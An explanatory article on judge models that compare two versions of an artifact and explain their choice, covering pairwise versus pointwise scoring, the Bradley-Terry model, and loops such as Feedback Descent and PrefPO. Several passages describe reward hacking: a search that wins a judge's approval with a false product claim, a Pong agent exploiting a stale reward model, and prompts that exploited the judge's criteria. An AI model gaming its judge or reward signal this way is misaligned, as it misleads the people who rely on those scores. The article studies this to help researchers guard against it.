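# Judge models that compare two versions and explain their choice: how they work and how far they can be trusted as an optimisation signal

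## Background: judge models, comparisons and optimisation

A judge model is a language model (or a vision-language model, which also takes images) that evaluates outputs, usually those of other models. Developers use judge models to assess qualities that no simple test can measure, such as whether a summary reads well, because asking people is slow and expensive. They may use the judgements to report how good a system is, or to steer the system by deciding which outputs an automatic process keeps. In the second case, the judge supplies an optimisation signal, which is any information that a search or training process uses to determine which outputs to favour.

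Suppose a shop wants to improve its description of a water bottle, which reads "Steel bottle, keeps drinks cold." A language model writes a new version: "Half-litre steel bottle. Keeps water cold for 24 hours and fits a bike cage." The shop shows both texts to a judge model and asks which is better and why. The judge picks the new one, explaining that it gives the bottle's size and how long it keeps water cold, and adds that buyers will want to know whether the lid leaks. The shop keeps the new text, passes the remark about the lid to the writing model and asks for another version.

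The description is the *artifact*, the thing the shop wants to improve. Any text can be an artifact, including a prompt, a program, code that draws a picture or a string of characters that represents a molecule. The best version so far is the *incumbent*, and a new version to be compared with it is a *candidate*. The model that writes candidates is the *proposer*. The judge returns a *verdict*, its choice between the two texts, and a *rationale*, its written explanation of the choice and of what could be better.

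### Scoring one text or comparing two

The shop could instead have asked for a mark out of ten for each description on its own. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, call this single-answer grading and contrast it with pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. *Pointwise scoring* is the broader term for judging one artifact alone, whether with a grade or a yes or no.

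Scores are hard to compare when judges use the scale differently. If one judge gives the old text a 7 and another gives the new text a 6, the new text may be worse, or the second judge may be stricter. A single judge's standards can also change over time. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a statistics paper, lists changing biases and overly generous or conservative marking among the problems with scores, and notes that comparisons avoid them. A strict judge and a lenient one can agree on which of two texts is better even if they would score each text differently.

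Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a variety of tasks. A single comparison was less noisy than a single score and typically faster to collect, but it carried less information. For example, "the new text is better" does not show how much better it is.

Another reason to have judge models compare answers is that they use few of the available marks when scoring. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 mark answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 distinct marks. On 7,000 pairs of answers, the marks tied 59.8% of the time. When the same model saw both answers together and could still declare a tie, it did so in 3.9% of cases. Landesberg also measured *recovery*, which is the judge's gain over random choice as a share of the gain from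 perfect choices. Recovery was 21.1% with marks and 61.2% with comparisons. Both figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs set an ordinary answer against an unhelpful one, but both methods were tested on the same pairs. The advantage of comparison was less reliable when the judge had to pick from four answers with a limited number of calls.

Fewer ties are an improvement only when the answers really differ. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, built pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. Four open-weight judge models were told to assess only the formatting. They gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but when asked to compare the answers, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. In another test, the researchers rewrote the answer a judge had ranked lower to sound more assertive,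 wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of preferences based on scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for two small OpenAI models. Their average scores for two sets of answers differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Both models still named winners in direct comparison, and the winners were often unstable on questions where the scores hardly differed.

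Comparisons detect smaller differences than scores do, whether or not those differences matter. When an optimisation loop tests its current text against a close rival, scores would often fail to separate them, but a comparison will nearly always produce a winner, even when neither text is better.

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, as Zheng and colleagues note, so ranking 20 descriptions by comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons. A loop with a single incumbent avoids most of these because it compares each candidate only with the incumbent.

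### The Bradley-Terry model

Enough comparisons can still produce a scale. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives every item a single number, its strength. In the form that Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, apply to judge models, the chance that item i beats item j is

P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two strengths, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference between them into a probability. A difference of zero gives a probability of one half.

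If the new bottle description has a strength of 1.2 and the old one 1.0, the gap is 0.2, and σ(0.2) is about 0.55. A judge that behaves as the model assumes will therefore pick the better text about 55% of the time, which is barely better than chance. If the new text has a strength of 4.0, the gap is 3 and the probability rises to about 95%. Adding 100 to every strength would change neither result, because the formula uses only differences. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge showed the same general pattern. Its comparisons were right 66.3% of the time when the reference scores were close together and 94.1% of the time when they were far apart.

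In practice, researchers mostly use the model to estimate strengths from observed wins. If text A beats text B in 80 comparisons out of 100, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap in strength is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If B beats C in 60 out of 100, the gap between them is about 0.41. The gaps add up to 1.79, so the model predicts that A will beat C about 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

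A judge may violate the assumption behind that prediction. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce its preferences. Qian and colleagues measure inconsistency by how often such cycles occur. People depart from the model in a simpler way, by sometimes making mistakes however large the gap in strength. To allow for this, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed that one answer in ten was random when they fitted the model to human choices between short video clips. With that allowance, the 95% in the bottle example drops to about 91%, and no gap can push the figure above 95%.

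### Searching over texts and training weights

A language model's output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers set during training. The bottle loop leaves the weights unchanged, so all the improvement is in the artifact and in the record of past remarks that the proposer reads before each attempt. *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, a Stanford AI Lab post that argues for this kind of search, points out a practical advantage of this approach. New feedback takes effect at once, without retraining, whereas changes to the weights can damage what the model had already learned. The post also calls the approach "early territory" whose limits nobody yet knows.

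Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. The model being trained, called the *policy*, produces outputs and receives a reward for each. It then becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with the highest rewards. A company that wants a model to write good descriptions of any product might train one this way, while a shop with one bottle to sell would search for a better description of it.

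*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method. The policy generates a group of answers to the same question, and a reward model, a judge or an automatic check scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's mean more likely and those below it less likely.

The size of the push, called the advantage, is the answer's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four descriptions with marks of 4, 6, 6 and 8 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. A judge that gives every description two marks too many therefore does no harm, because the excess cancels, but one that does this only for flowery prose will train the policy to write flowery prose. If all four descriptions get a 6, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level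 Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes this problem when answers are too similar, but a judge that uses only a few distinct marks can cause it even when the answers differ.

### Why approval and quality can part

The shop wants a text that informs buyers and sells bottles. The judge's approval is a *proxy* for that, a substitute that is easier to measure. To find out how good the proxy is, someone has to check it against a *gold measure*, a measure of quality they trust more, such as human labels, tests or a stronger judge.

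A proxy can agree with the gold measure overall and still be a poor guide to individual choices. Across 5,000 prompts, the scores from Landesberg's GPT-5 judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but the correlation was only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement arose because some prompts get better answers than others, which doesn't help when choosing among answers to one prompt. The judge found the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

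Selection makes the problem worse because it favours texts that the judge has overrated. Suppose the judge's mark is a text's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The proposer writes 100 candidates and the shop takes the one with the highest mark. On average, half of that text's lead over the average candidate is quality and half is error. In this simple case, more candidates still bring better texts, but the marks rise twice as fast as the quality.

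In practice, a judge's errors often follow a pattern, and more searching can then make the text worse. Suppose the judge favours bold claims. Eventually the proposer writes that the bottle "keeps ice frozen for a week", which is false, and that version wins. The judge praises the claim in its rationale, the next candidate exaggerates further, and approval rises while the description gets worse. Optimisation that raises the judge's approval without raising quality on the gold measure is called *judge exploitation*, or reward hacking. It can happen without the proposer intending to deceive, because the process keeps whichever version wins.

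Christiano and colleagues ran into this with a reward model trained only on comparisons from the start of a run, which captured only part of the goal. On the video game Pong, the agent that maximised it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers concluded that the comparisons need to continue while the agent learns, so that the reward model also covers the agent's new behaviour. *DeepSeekMath* describes another common safeguard, a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model from which training began.

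### History

Researchers were training models on comparisons before language models served as judges. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to specify by hand. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a language model choose between pairs of answers according to a short list of written principles on harmlessness, while people continued to label helpfulness. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested how closely such a judge matches people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Other work used written criticism to improve outputs. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model draft an answer, criticise it and revise it, without any training. Results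 improved by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, but hardly at all in mathematics, where the model seldom identified its own mistakes. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) passed criticism backwards through chains of model calls, by analogy with the gradients that adjust a neural network's weights, and used it to improve prompts, code and molecules. Self-Refine returns its latest revision by default, without checking that it is better than the earlier drafts. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) added that check to every round by comparing each new version with the incumbent, the best version so far, and recording a verdict and a rationale.

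## The comparison loop, step by step

Feedback Descent, which Lee and colleagues first posted in November 2025, is a general version of the loop that improved the water bottle's description. Later designs change which text the proposer rewrites, the judge's input, or whether the judge outputs reasons.

### The algorithm

An evaluator, E, takes a candidate x and the incumbent x* and returns a pair:

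E(x, x*) → (p, r).

The verdict p is 1 if the evaluator prefers the candidate and 0 if it prefers the incumbent, and r is the rationale. In the Stanford AI Lab post, the evaluator can be a judge model, a person, or a program that turns measurements into text.

Before the first round, a language model writes an artifact from the task description alone, and this becomes the incumbent. The history of rationales, R, is empty. Each round t then has four steps:

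1. The proposer M reads the incumbent and the history and writes a candidate, xₜ = M(x*ₜ, Rₜ₋₁). Its instructions are short: address past criticism and preserve what already works.
2. The evaluator compares the candidate with the incumbent and returns pₜ and rₜ.
3. The loop adds the candidate and its rationale to the history, so that Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ ∪ {(xₜ, rₜ)}.
4. If pₜ = 1, the candidate becomes the new incumbent. If pₜ = 0, the old incumbent stays.

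The search ends after a fixed number of rounds, T, or earlier if k candidates in a row fail to win. Lee and colleagues ran 5 rounds for drawings, 10 or 15 for prompts, and 1,000 for molecules.

Step 3 happens whatever the verdict. A losing candidate leaves the artifact unchanged, but the proposer still receives the judge's explanation of why the candidate lost. This matters most late in a search, when the incumbent is hard to beat and most candidates lose.

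Errors matter more in step 4, because a single wrong verdict can replace a good artifact with a worse one, and the algorithm has no step for restoring the better one.

The name refers to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. A rationale such as "the horn needs a clearer shape" also suggests what to change. But Lee and colleagues caution that such feedback is approximate and sometimes contradictory, and that their loop has no comparable guarantee of reaching a good solution. Rationales can also go out of date. A complaint about the legs stays in the history after they have been fixed in a later drawing, and the proposer has to work out that it no longer applies.

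### Three rounds on a drawing

The paper's running example is a unicorn drawn in SVG, a text format that describes shapes and colours. A language model can write the code, and a program turns it into an image for a vision-language judge. For a realistic style, the judge's rubric rewards a horn in the centre of the forehead and four distinct legs that connect properly to the body, and it penalises fused legs and cartoonish proportions.

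The rounds below illustrate the loop with made-up verdicts and rationales that follow this rubric. The search starts with a drawing whose legs are below the body but detached from it, and whose horn grows out of the nose.

| Round | What the candidate changes | p | Rationale | Incumbent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joins the legs to the body | 1 | "The animal can now stand. Move the horn from the nose to the centre of the forehead." | Candidate 1 |
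| 2 | Moves the horn and adds dark shading | 0 | "The horn is right, but the shading merges the hind legs into one. Keep all four distinct." | Candidate 1 |
| 3 | Moves the horn and adds light shading | 1 | "The horn and legs are both right. The neck is too short for the head." | Candidate 3 |

Candidate 2 corrects the horn, as the first rationale recommended, but loses because it introduces dark shading. The loop rejects the whole drawing, including the corrected horn, and round 3 starts again from candidate 1. The proposer now has both rationales, one on where to put the horn and one on avoiding dark shading. If the loop had stored rationales only from winning rounds, the proposer could easily have repeated the dark shading. With k = 2, a second loss in a row would have ended the search with the horn still on the nose.

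The runs differed somewhat from the paper's algorithm. The Stanford AI Lab post describes "a small frontier of top-performing candidates", whereas the algorithm keeps one incumbent. The molecule runs fit the post's description, since they used batches of eight and showed the proposer the ten best molecules so far. For the drawings, an appendix to the paper mentions accumulating "winning rationales". If this means only rationales from winning candidates, the drawing runs discarded the rationales from losing candidates, which the algorithm is designed to keep.

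### Where the verdicts came from

Lee and colleagues tested the method on drawings, prompts and molecules, but used a judge model to choose the winner only for drawings. GPT-5-mini compared the two images, and its verdict counted only if it chose the same image in both orders.

For prompts, the verdict was based on accuracy. The candidate and the incumbent both ran on training examples, and a scoring program checked the results. A language model then helped to write the rationale. It sorted through four groups of examples: those only the candidate got right, those only the incumbent got right, those both got right and those both got wrong. For each group it suggested about 20 patterns, such as one prompt failing on questions about dates. The same model marked which examples fitted each pattern, and a statistical test removed patterns that were not associated with a difference in results.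 The test was lenient, because with about 80 patterns and a significance threshold of 0.1, as many as eight could pass by chance, although further filters would remove some of them.

For molecules, docking software predicted how tightly each one would bind to a target protein, and the score combined this with a measure of drug-likeness. The loop found molecules that scored higher than 99.9% of the 260,000 compounds in a database. Only the drawing task tests whether a model can pick the better of two artifacts, so the molecule and prompt results don't show whether it can.

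### Results on drawings

The drawing test covered a unicorn, a robot, a mushroom and a city skyline, each in five styles. Lee and colleagues compared the drawings produced after five rounds of search with those from direct prompting, in which a model receives the full rubric and tries to produce its best design at once. Some searches started from drawings made without the rubric, and others from the drawings made with it that the judge ranked highest.

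From the plain start, Feedback Descent won 100% of comparisons in 19 of the 20 combinations of subject and style, and 83.3% in the other. From the stronger start, it won 100% in 13 of the 20, and its lowest result was 50%, for a skyline in the style of an ink wash painting. The samples were probably small, since a win rate of 94.1% would fit 16 wins out of 17, and 89.5% would fit 17 out of 19.

GPT-5-mini guided the search, and the paper doesn't mention any other model or person scoring the finished drawings. In some runs GPT-5-mini also wrote the drawings. The win rates therefore measure the judge's approval, and there is no gold measure to check that approval against.

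Part of the success also follows from the loop's design, because a drawing replaces the incumbent only when the judge prefers it. A judge with consistent preferences must therefore rank the last incumbent above the first. The proposer still had to find drawings that the judge preferred, and it usually did so within five rounds, which is evidence that a model can improve on its own first attempt by the judge's standards. Showing that the drawings were better by other standards would require ratings from people, or at least from a different judge.

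### Results on prompts

In the prompt experiments, accuracy on test examples that the search never used provides an independent measure. Lee and colleagues compared their method mainly with GEPA, a specialised prompt optimiser in which a language model reads records of past runs and proposes new instructions. They also compared it with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier. They took the competing methods' scores from the GEPA paper and matched the number of runs that each method could use.

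The four tasks were answering questions that need facts from several sources (HotpotQA), following instructions (IFBench), finding evidence to check a claim (HoVer), and delegating work to another model without revealing private details (PUPA).

| Task | Qwen3-8B: Feedback Descent | Qwen3-8B: GEPA | Qwen3-8B: GRPO | GPT-4.1 mini: Feedback Descent | GPT-4.1 mini: GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.00 | 62.33 | 43.33 | 68.33 | 69.00 |
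| IFBench | 38.78 | 38.61 | 35.88 | 54.59 | 52.72 |
| HoVer | 60.00 | 52.33 | 38.67 | 57.67 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 90.90 | 91.85 | 86.66 | 85.66 | 94.47 |

Feedback Descent beat GRPO on all four tasks, but won only four of its eight comparisons with GEPA. Its largest wins over GEPA were on HoVer, by 7.7 and 6.0 points, and its largest loss was on PUPA with GPT-4.1 mini, by 8.8 points. Averaged over the four tasks, Feedback Descent and GEPA are about a point apart on Qwen3-8B and less than half a point apart on GPT-4.1 mini, with each method ahead on one model. In the preprint's abstract, Lee and colleagues list GEPA among the methods that Feedback Descent outperforms, but in their ICLR 2026 abstract they write that it "matches" GEPA, which fits these scores better.

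### PrefPO: rewriting the loser

A fairer test of a judge model would let it steer the search and then measure the result another way. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) did this for prompts. The method needs a starting prompt and a plain-language description of good output. It keeps a pool of prompts, and if the pool has only one, a model writes a variant to compare it with.

In each round, PrefPO picks two prompts at random from a pool and runs both. The judge compares the outputs against the criteria and returns a verdict and feedback. The proposer then rewrites the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. The proposer can read that round's whole exchange with the judge, but feedback from earlier rounds does not build up as it does in Feedback Descent.

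Rewriting the loser makes sense because the judge's feedback is mostly about what the loser got wrong, and the repaired version may turn out better than the winner. PrefPO also keeps every prompt in the pool. If the judge picks the wrong winner, the proposer spends a round repairing the wrong prompt, but the better one remains available. Because no prompt is discarded, the method needs a separate way to choose the final one.

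The judge receives only the outputs, not the prompts that produced them. A prompt that calls for careful checking therefore gets no credit unless the answers improve. The judge also can't penalise odd instructions directly, and some of the resulting prompts exploited the criteria, although fewer did than with TextGrad.

Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO on nine sets of reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-4o answered the problems, while GPT-5 acted as both judge and proposer for 15 rounds. Average accuracy was 87.5% when the judge saw the correct answer beside each response and 83.9% when it did not. GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 71.3%, and three other optimisers, including GEPA and TextGrad, scored between 85.0% and 87.3%.

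Labels made little difference on six of the nine tasks. On the other three, removing them lowered performance by 8.5 to 14.1 percentage points. The largest drop was in a task about ambiguous pronouns, where the model has to decide whom a word such as "they" refers to. On this task, Singhal and colleagues measured how often the judge picked the prompt that performed better, counting ties as correct. With 50 labelled examples, it did so 90% of the time. Without labels, its accuracy ranged from 42% to 54% regardless of the number of examples, and the average rewrite made the prompt worse.

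The label-free search still finished at 67.7% on the pronoun task, compared with 54.8% for the simple prompt. The judge probably contributed little to this gain. One of the two starting prompts already contained an instruction for GPT-4o to think step by step, and the search produced 15 more prompts to choose from. The final choice for these tasks also appears to have relied on accuracy on a separate validation set. If so, the judge worked without labels, but the process as a whole still used correct answers.

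The judge did much better on IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 writing tasks with explicit requirements such as a word limit or a banned letter. It again saw no labels, but it picked the better prompt about 82% of the time, presumably because it could check most requirements by reading the output. PrefPO found prompts that passed all 20 runs on 82.4% of the tasks. TextGrad did so on 84.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Here too, PrefPO chose the final prompt by how often each one passed in 20 runs, not by the judge's preference.

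A further test on IFEval-Hard varied the judge and the proposer separately. With GPT-4o in both roles, PrefPO succeeded on 68.2% of tasks. Using GPT-5 as the judge raised this to 74.3%, while using GPT-5 as the proposer raised it to 79.7%. In this test, writing a good revision was harder than judging.

### A verdict without reasons

In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a judge that gives no rationale. They added it to three existing search systems: GEPA, which improves prompts, and ADRS and ShinkaEvolve, which improve programs. Each system changes a parent version to propose a child, then decides whether to add the child to the pool from which it chooses later parents. This accept-or-reject step, called the gate, normally depends on a numerical score.

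For each of three training examples, the judge at the new gate receives the input, the parent's output and the child's output, and returns only "better" or "worse". The child passes if it wins at least two of the three comparisons. The proposer gets no advice from the judge, only whatever feedback the search system already provides.

Liu and colleagues tried several versions of the judge. The simplest gives the judge no extra guidance. Another, Adaptive Focus, tells the judge to look for a correct answer, sound reasoning or overall quality, and can switch between them every ten rounds. Others show the judge a few examples or pool its verdicts into ratings.

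They tested six versions on all 20 combinations of the four prompt tasks above and five model configurations. In every combination, at least one version matched or beat ordinary GEPA. This comparison favours the six versions, because the best of six noisy scores will often beat a single score by luck. On its own, the plain judge beat GEPA in 11 combinations, tied in one and lost in eight. Adaptive Focus beat GEPA in 17 and lost in three.

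Many individual differences are too small to trust, because the test sets had only 30 to 50 examples and results varied a lot between runs. When Liu and colleagues ran one rating-based version three times on HotpotQA with different random seeds, it scored 57.6, 68.4 and 61.2.

It is also unclear whether the judge replaced the score in the GEPA experiments. The main text presents the judge as a substitute for the score at the gate. According to the appendices, however, the judge acts after GEPA's usual score check, and a child goes on to full validation only if it passes both. If the experiments ran that way, they show that a judge can add something to a score, but not that it can replace one. With the extra filter, the versions without ratings needed about 1.7 times as many model calls as ordinary GEPA.

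The program experiments come closer to testing the judge on its own, because one version chose parents without using a task score. It was tested on five pairings of a task with a search system, each with two judges, for ten comparisons in total. It beat the normal system in four and lost in six. It also beat a version whose judge graded each program separately in eight of the ten, with one tie, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that comparisons distinguish candidates of similar quality better than scores do.

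The judge was more useful alongside the full task score. When the system still chose parents by score, adding the judge beat the normal system in six comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. The largest gains were in circle packing, where the aim is to maximise the sum of the circles' radii. On ADRS the total rose from 1.92 to 2.25 with one judge and from 2.05 to 2.25 with the other. The normal system does not use a judge, so the difference of 0.13 between its two totals presumably comes from chance variation between runs.

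The table sets these designs side by side, including the two Feedback Descent tasks in which a measurement took the judge's place.

| Design | What the judge sees | What it returns | What the verdict decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Descent, drawings (Lee and colleagues) | Both images and a style rubric | A verdict and a rationale | Which drawing is the incumbent |
| Feedback Descent, prompts (Lee and colleagues) | No judge model: accuracy on training examples | A verdict from accuracy and a rationale listing patterns in the results | Which prompt is the incumbent |
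| Feedback Descent, molecules (Lee and colleagues) | No judge model: docking and drug-likeness scores | A score and chemical data | Which molecules the proposer builds on |
| PrefPO (Singhal and colleagues) | Outputs of both prompts and the criteria, sometimes with correct answers, but never the prompts | A verdict and feedback | Which prompt the proposer rewrites |
| Pairwise validator (Liu and colleagues) | An input with the parent's and child's outputs, sometimes with a rubric or examples | "Better" or "worse" for each of three inputs | Whether the child enters the pool |

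## How a judge is prompted or trained to compare

Every round of a comparison loop depends on the judge's verdict. The wording of the prompt and any special training the judge has had both affect how often that verdict is right.

### One judging call

Suppose the bottle loop has reached its second round. The incumbent gives the bottle's size and cooling time, and the proposer has acted on the remark about the lid. The shop could send the judge this prompt:

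> Compare two descriptions of the same product, written for an online shop.
>
> Facts: steel water bottle; holds half a litre; keeps drinks cold for 24 hours; fits a bicycle cage; lid passed a leak test; dishwasher-safe.
>
> Criteria, most important first: (1) The facts support every claim. (2) The text answers questions buyers are likely to have. (3) It has no more than 30 words.
>
> Description 1: "Half-litre steel bottle. Keeps water cold for 24 hours and fits a bike cage."
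>
> Description 2: "Half-litre steel bottle with a leakproof lid. Keeps water cold for 24 hours and fits a bike cage."
>
> Compare the descriptions on each criterion, quoting the words that make the difference. Then name one change that would improve the better description. End with "Preferred: 1" or "Preferred: 2".

A useful reply would be:

> Both descriptions are accurate and short enough. Description 2 adds "with a leakproof lid", which matters to anyone who carries the bottle in a bag. It could also mention that the bottle is dishwasher-safe. Preferred: 2

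The list of facts lets the judge check each claim, such as whether the lid is leakproof, instead of having to guess. For questions with a known answer, a reference answer serves the same purpose. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which adding a reference answer brought judges closer to human opinion.

Feedback Descent asks its judge for one improvement to the better description, which suits the method because its proposer revises the winner. PrefPO revises the losing version, so Singhal and colleagues ask their judge what was wrong with it.

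### Criteria and labels

Two texts can both be helpful and still differ on the quality that matters to the user, so most judging prompts state the criteria. Lee and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for drawings of realistic unicorns. The judge must first check proportions, such as a neck about one and a half times as long as the head. The rubric ends with tiebreakers for cases where both drawings are plausible.

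The alternative is to let the judge choose its own criteria. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges that learned to do this without specific instructions. Before giving a verdict, the judges listed criteria, wrote their own reference answers and rechecked the responses. Explicitly telling a judge to plan its evaluation first raised accuracy on three test sets and lowered it on three, by at most 2.3 percentage points.

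A judge that invents its own criteria may choose ones that fit the texts well, but it can change them between rounds. It might prefer a description in one round because it is informative, then reject the same description in the next because it is long. With fixed criteria, the stated standard is at least the same for every candidate.

The labels "Description 1" and "Description 2" hide which text is the incumbent. Revealing this could bias the judge towards the established text, or towards the revision as a presumed improvement. Singhal and colleagues also number the two outputs as a precaution, but they did not measure its effect. The proposer, however, must be told which text is which, and Lee and colleagues' proposer template labels the two prompts "Baseline" and "Challenger".

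### Asking in both orders

Neutral labels don't help if the incumbent always comes first, because many judges have a *position bias*, a tendency to favour whichever text comes first (or, for some judges, second). The usual remedy is the *two-order rule*, under which the judge compares the texts twice, in opposite orders, and a verdict is accepted only if both answers name the same winner. A judge that always chose the first text would name a different winner in each order, so no candidate could win through position alone.

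Lee and colleagues apply the rule to drawings. If the two answers disagree, the loop repeats the comparison, up to three times. If there is still no consistent winner, it discards the comparison and keeps the incumbent. A comparison takes two calls if the first two answers agree, and an unresolved one takes six if the limit of three includes the first attempt. Retries settle some comparisons in which the judge's answers merely fluctuated, but they also make it more likely that two answers will agree by chance.

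Other researchers keep the conflicting answers and average them. For example, *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for judges of legal answers, runs each pair in both orders and averages the two results.

When many texts need ranking, position bias can cancel out without repeated comparisons. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) arrange 16 responses in a ring and compare each with its neighbour. This takes 16 calls, whereas comparing every possible pair would take 120. Each response appears once in first place and once in second, so none gets the better position more often than another, though individual verdicts may still be biased.

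### Reading the verdict as a probability

Before a judge writes "1" or "2", it assigns a probability to each. If only the written number is used, a 51% preference counts the same as a 99% one. Suppose the judge gives the new bottle description a 90% chance of being better when it comes second, but 40% when it comes first. The answers conflict under the two-order rule, but the probabilities average 65%, which favours the new description.

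Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this idea on GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 and 2024. They used two sets of answer pairs with known preferences, RewardBench and MT-Bench. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.7% on RewardBench when the researchers combined its verdicts from the two orders, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before picking a winner. Conflicting verdicts counted as ties, worth half a point, so the gain came from pairs where the order changed the verdict. In those pairs, the strength of each preference still helped to identify the better answer.

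Averaging over the judge's answer probabilities beat taking its most likely answer in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, question format, data and prompt. The gains were largest for weak judges. When judges compared two responses directly without giving reasons, averaging raised Llama-3.1-8B from 58.9% to 68.6% on RewardBench, but GPT-4o only from 89.7% to 90.5%. In these comparisons, the averaging method also combined the results from both orders of the responses before choosing a winner, which probably accounts for much of the gain.

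Some providers don't reveal these probabilities. A loop can estimate them by sending the judge the same question many times and counting the answers, but this is expensive. Whitehouse and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 answers, which raised their 8-billion-parameter judge's score on PPE, a large test set, from 59.8% to 61.3%, and their 70-billion-parameter judge's score from 69.6% to 70.4%.

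The bottle prompt doesn't offer a tie. Wang and colleagues found that a forced choice worked best overall. With Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, accuracy was 74.2% with two options, 73.2% with a tie added and 70.0% with five grades of preference. But every pair in their accuracy tests had a known winner, so a tie could never be fully correct. In a loop, the candidate is often no better than the incumbent, and a tie would be a reasonable answer. Even without a tie option, the loop can treat conflicting verdicts under the two-order rule as a tie and keep the incumbent.

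### Reasons before or after the verdict

A language model writes its reply in sequence, and each word depends on those before it. A judge's reasons can therefore change its verdict only if it writes them first, because reasons written afterwards can only explain a choice it has already made.

Wang and colleagues asked the same judges to compare answers with and without writing a brief explanation before the verdict. The table gives accuracy in percent, using probabilities averaged over both answer orders.

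| Judge | RewardBench, with reasons | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with reasons | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7 | 48.8 | 75.4 | 33.4 |

Reasons helped the small judges in every comparison. They helped GPT-4o on one data set and hurt it on the other. Without reasons, Prometheus-2-7B did worse than guessing, presumably because it had been trained to write feedback first.

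When the judges gave scores instead of choosing a winner, they were more accurate without reasons in 30 of 40 cases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to what they call sharpening, in which a judge that has written out one line of argument assigns nearly all the probability to its conclusion, so the probabilities no longer show how close the decision was. In GPT-4o's comparisons on RewardBench, reasoning reduced the average spread of the probabilities from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. An optimisation loop that reads these probabilities therefore gains little from them after the judge has reasoned.

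These results come from older models, brief explanations and one prompt for each format. They may not hold for newer models trained to reason at length before they answer. PrefPO's judge, GPT-5, is one such model. Singhal and colleagues ask it to state its preference before its feedback, but it reasons in hidden text before writing either.

### Building a rationale from test results

In Lee and colleagues' prompt experiments, where test results decide the winner, the rationale lists patterns in what each prompt got right or wrong. Some patterns concern the question, such as whether it asks for a date, and others the response. Each pattern must pass three checks before it reaches the proposer.

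The main measure is *lift*, the rate of an outcome among examples that fit the pattern, divided by its rate among all examples. Suppose there are 40 examples, and on 8 of them (20%) the candidate prompt succeeds where the other prompt fails. Ten of the 40 examples ask for a date, and 5 of those 10 (50%) have this outcome. The lift for date questions is 50% / 20% = 2.5.

Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of an overlap at least this large if dates made no difference, which here is about 1.5%. If only four questions asked for a date and two were among the 8, the lift would still be 2.5, but the probability would be about 17%. Lee and colleagues keep a pattern if this probability is below 10%, at least three examples support it, and the lift is at least 2.0 (1.5 for examples that both prompts got wrong). The date pattern passes in the first case but not in the second.

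The proposer receives the surviving patterns with these statistics, along with a warning that the sample is small and that the new prompt must work on thousands of unseen cases. The checks make a pattern less likely to be a coincidence, but they don't show that it caused the difference. For example, date questions might also be the longest ones, and length might be the real problem.

### Training a judge by imitation

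Prometheus 2, from 2024, is an early example of a judge trained to compare and explain. Kim and colleagues started with 20,000 instructions, each with five responses that already had grades from 1 to 5. Pairing the responses produced ten comparisons per instruction, or 200,000 in total, and the response with the higher grade in each pair won. GPT-4 wrote feedback on what the two responses had in common and how they differed.

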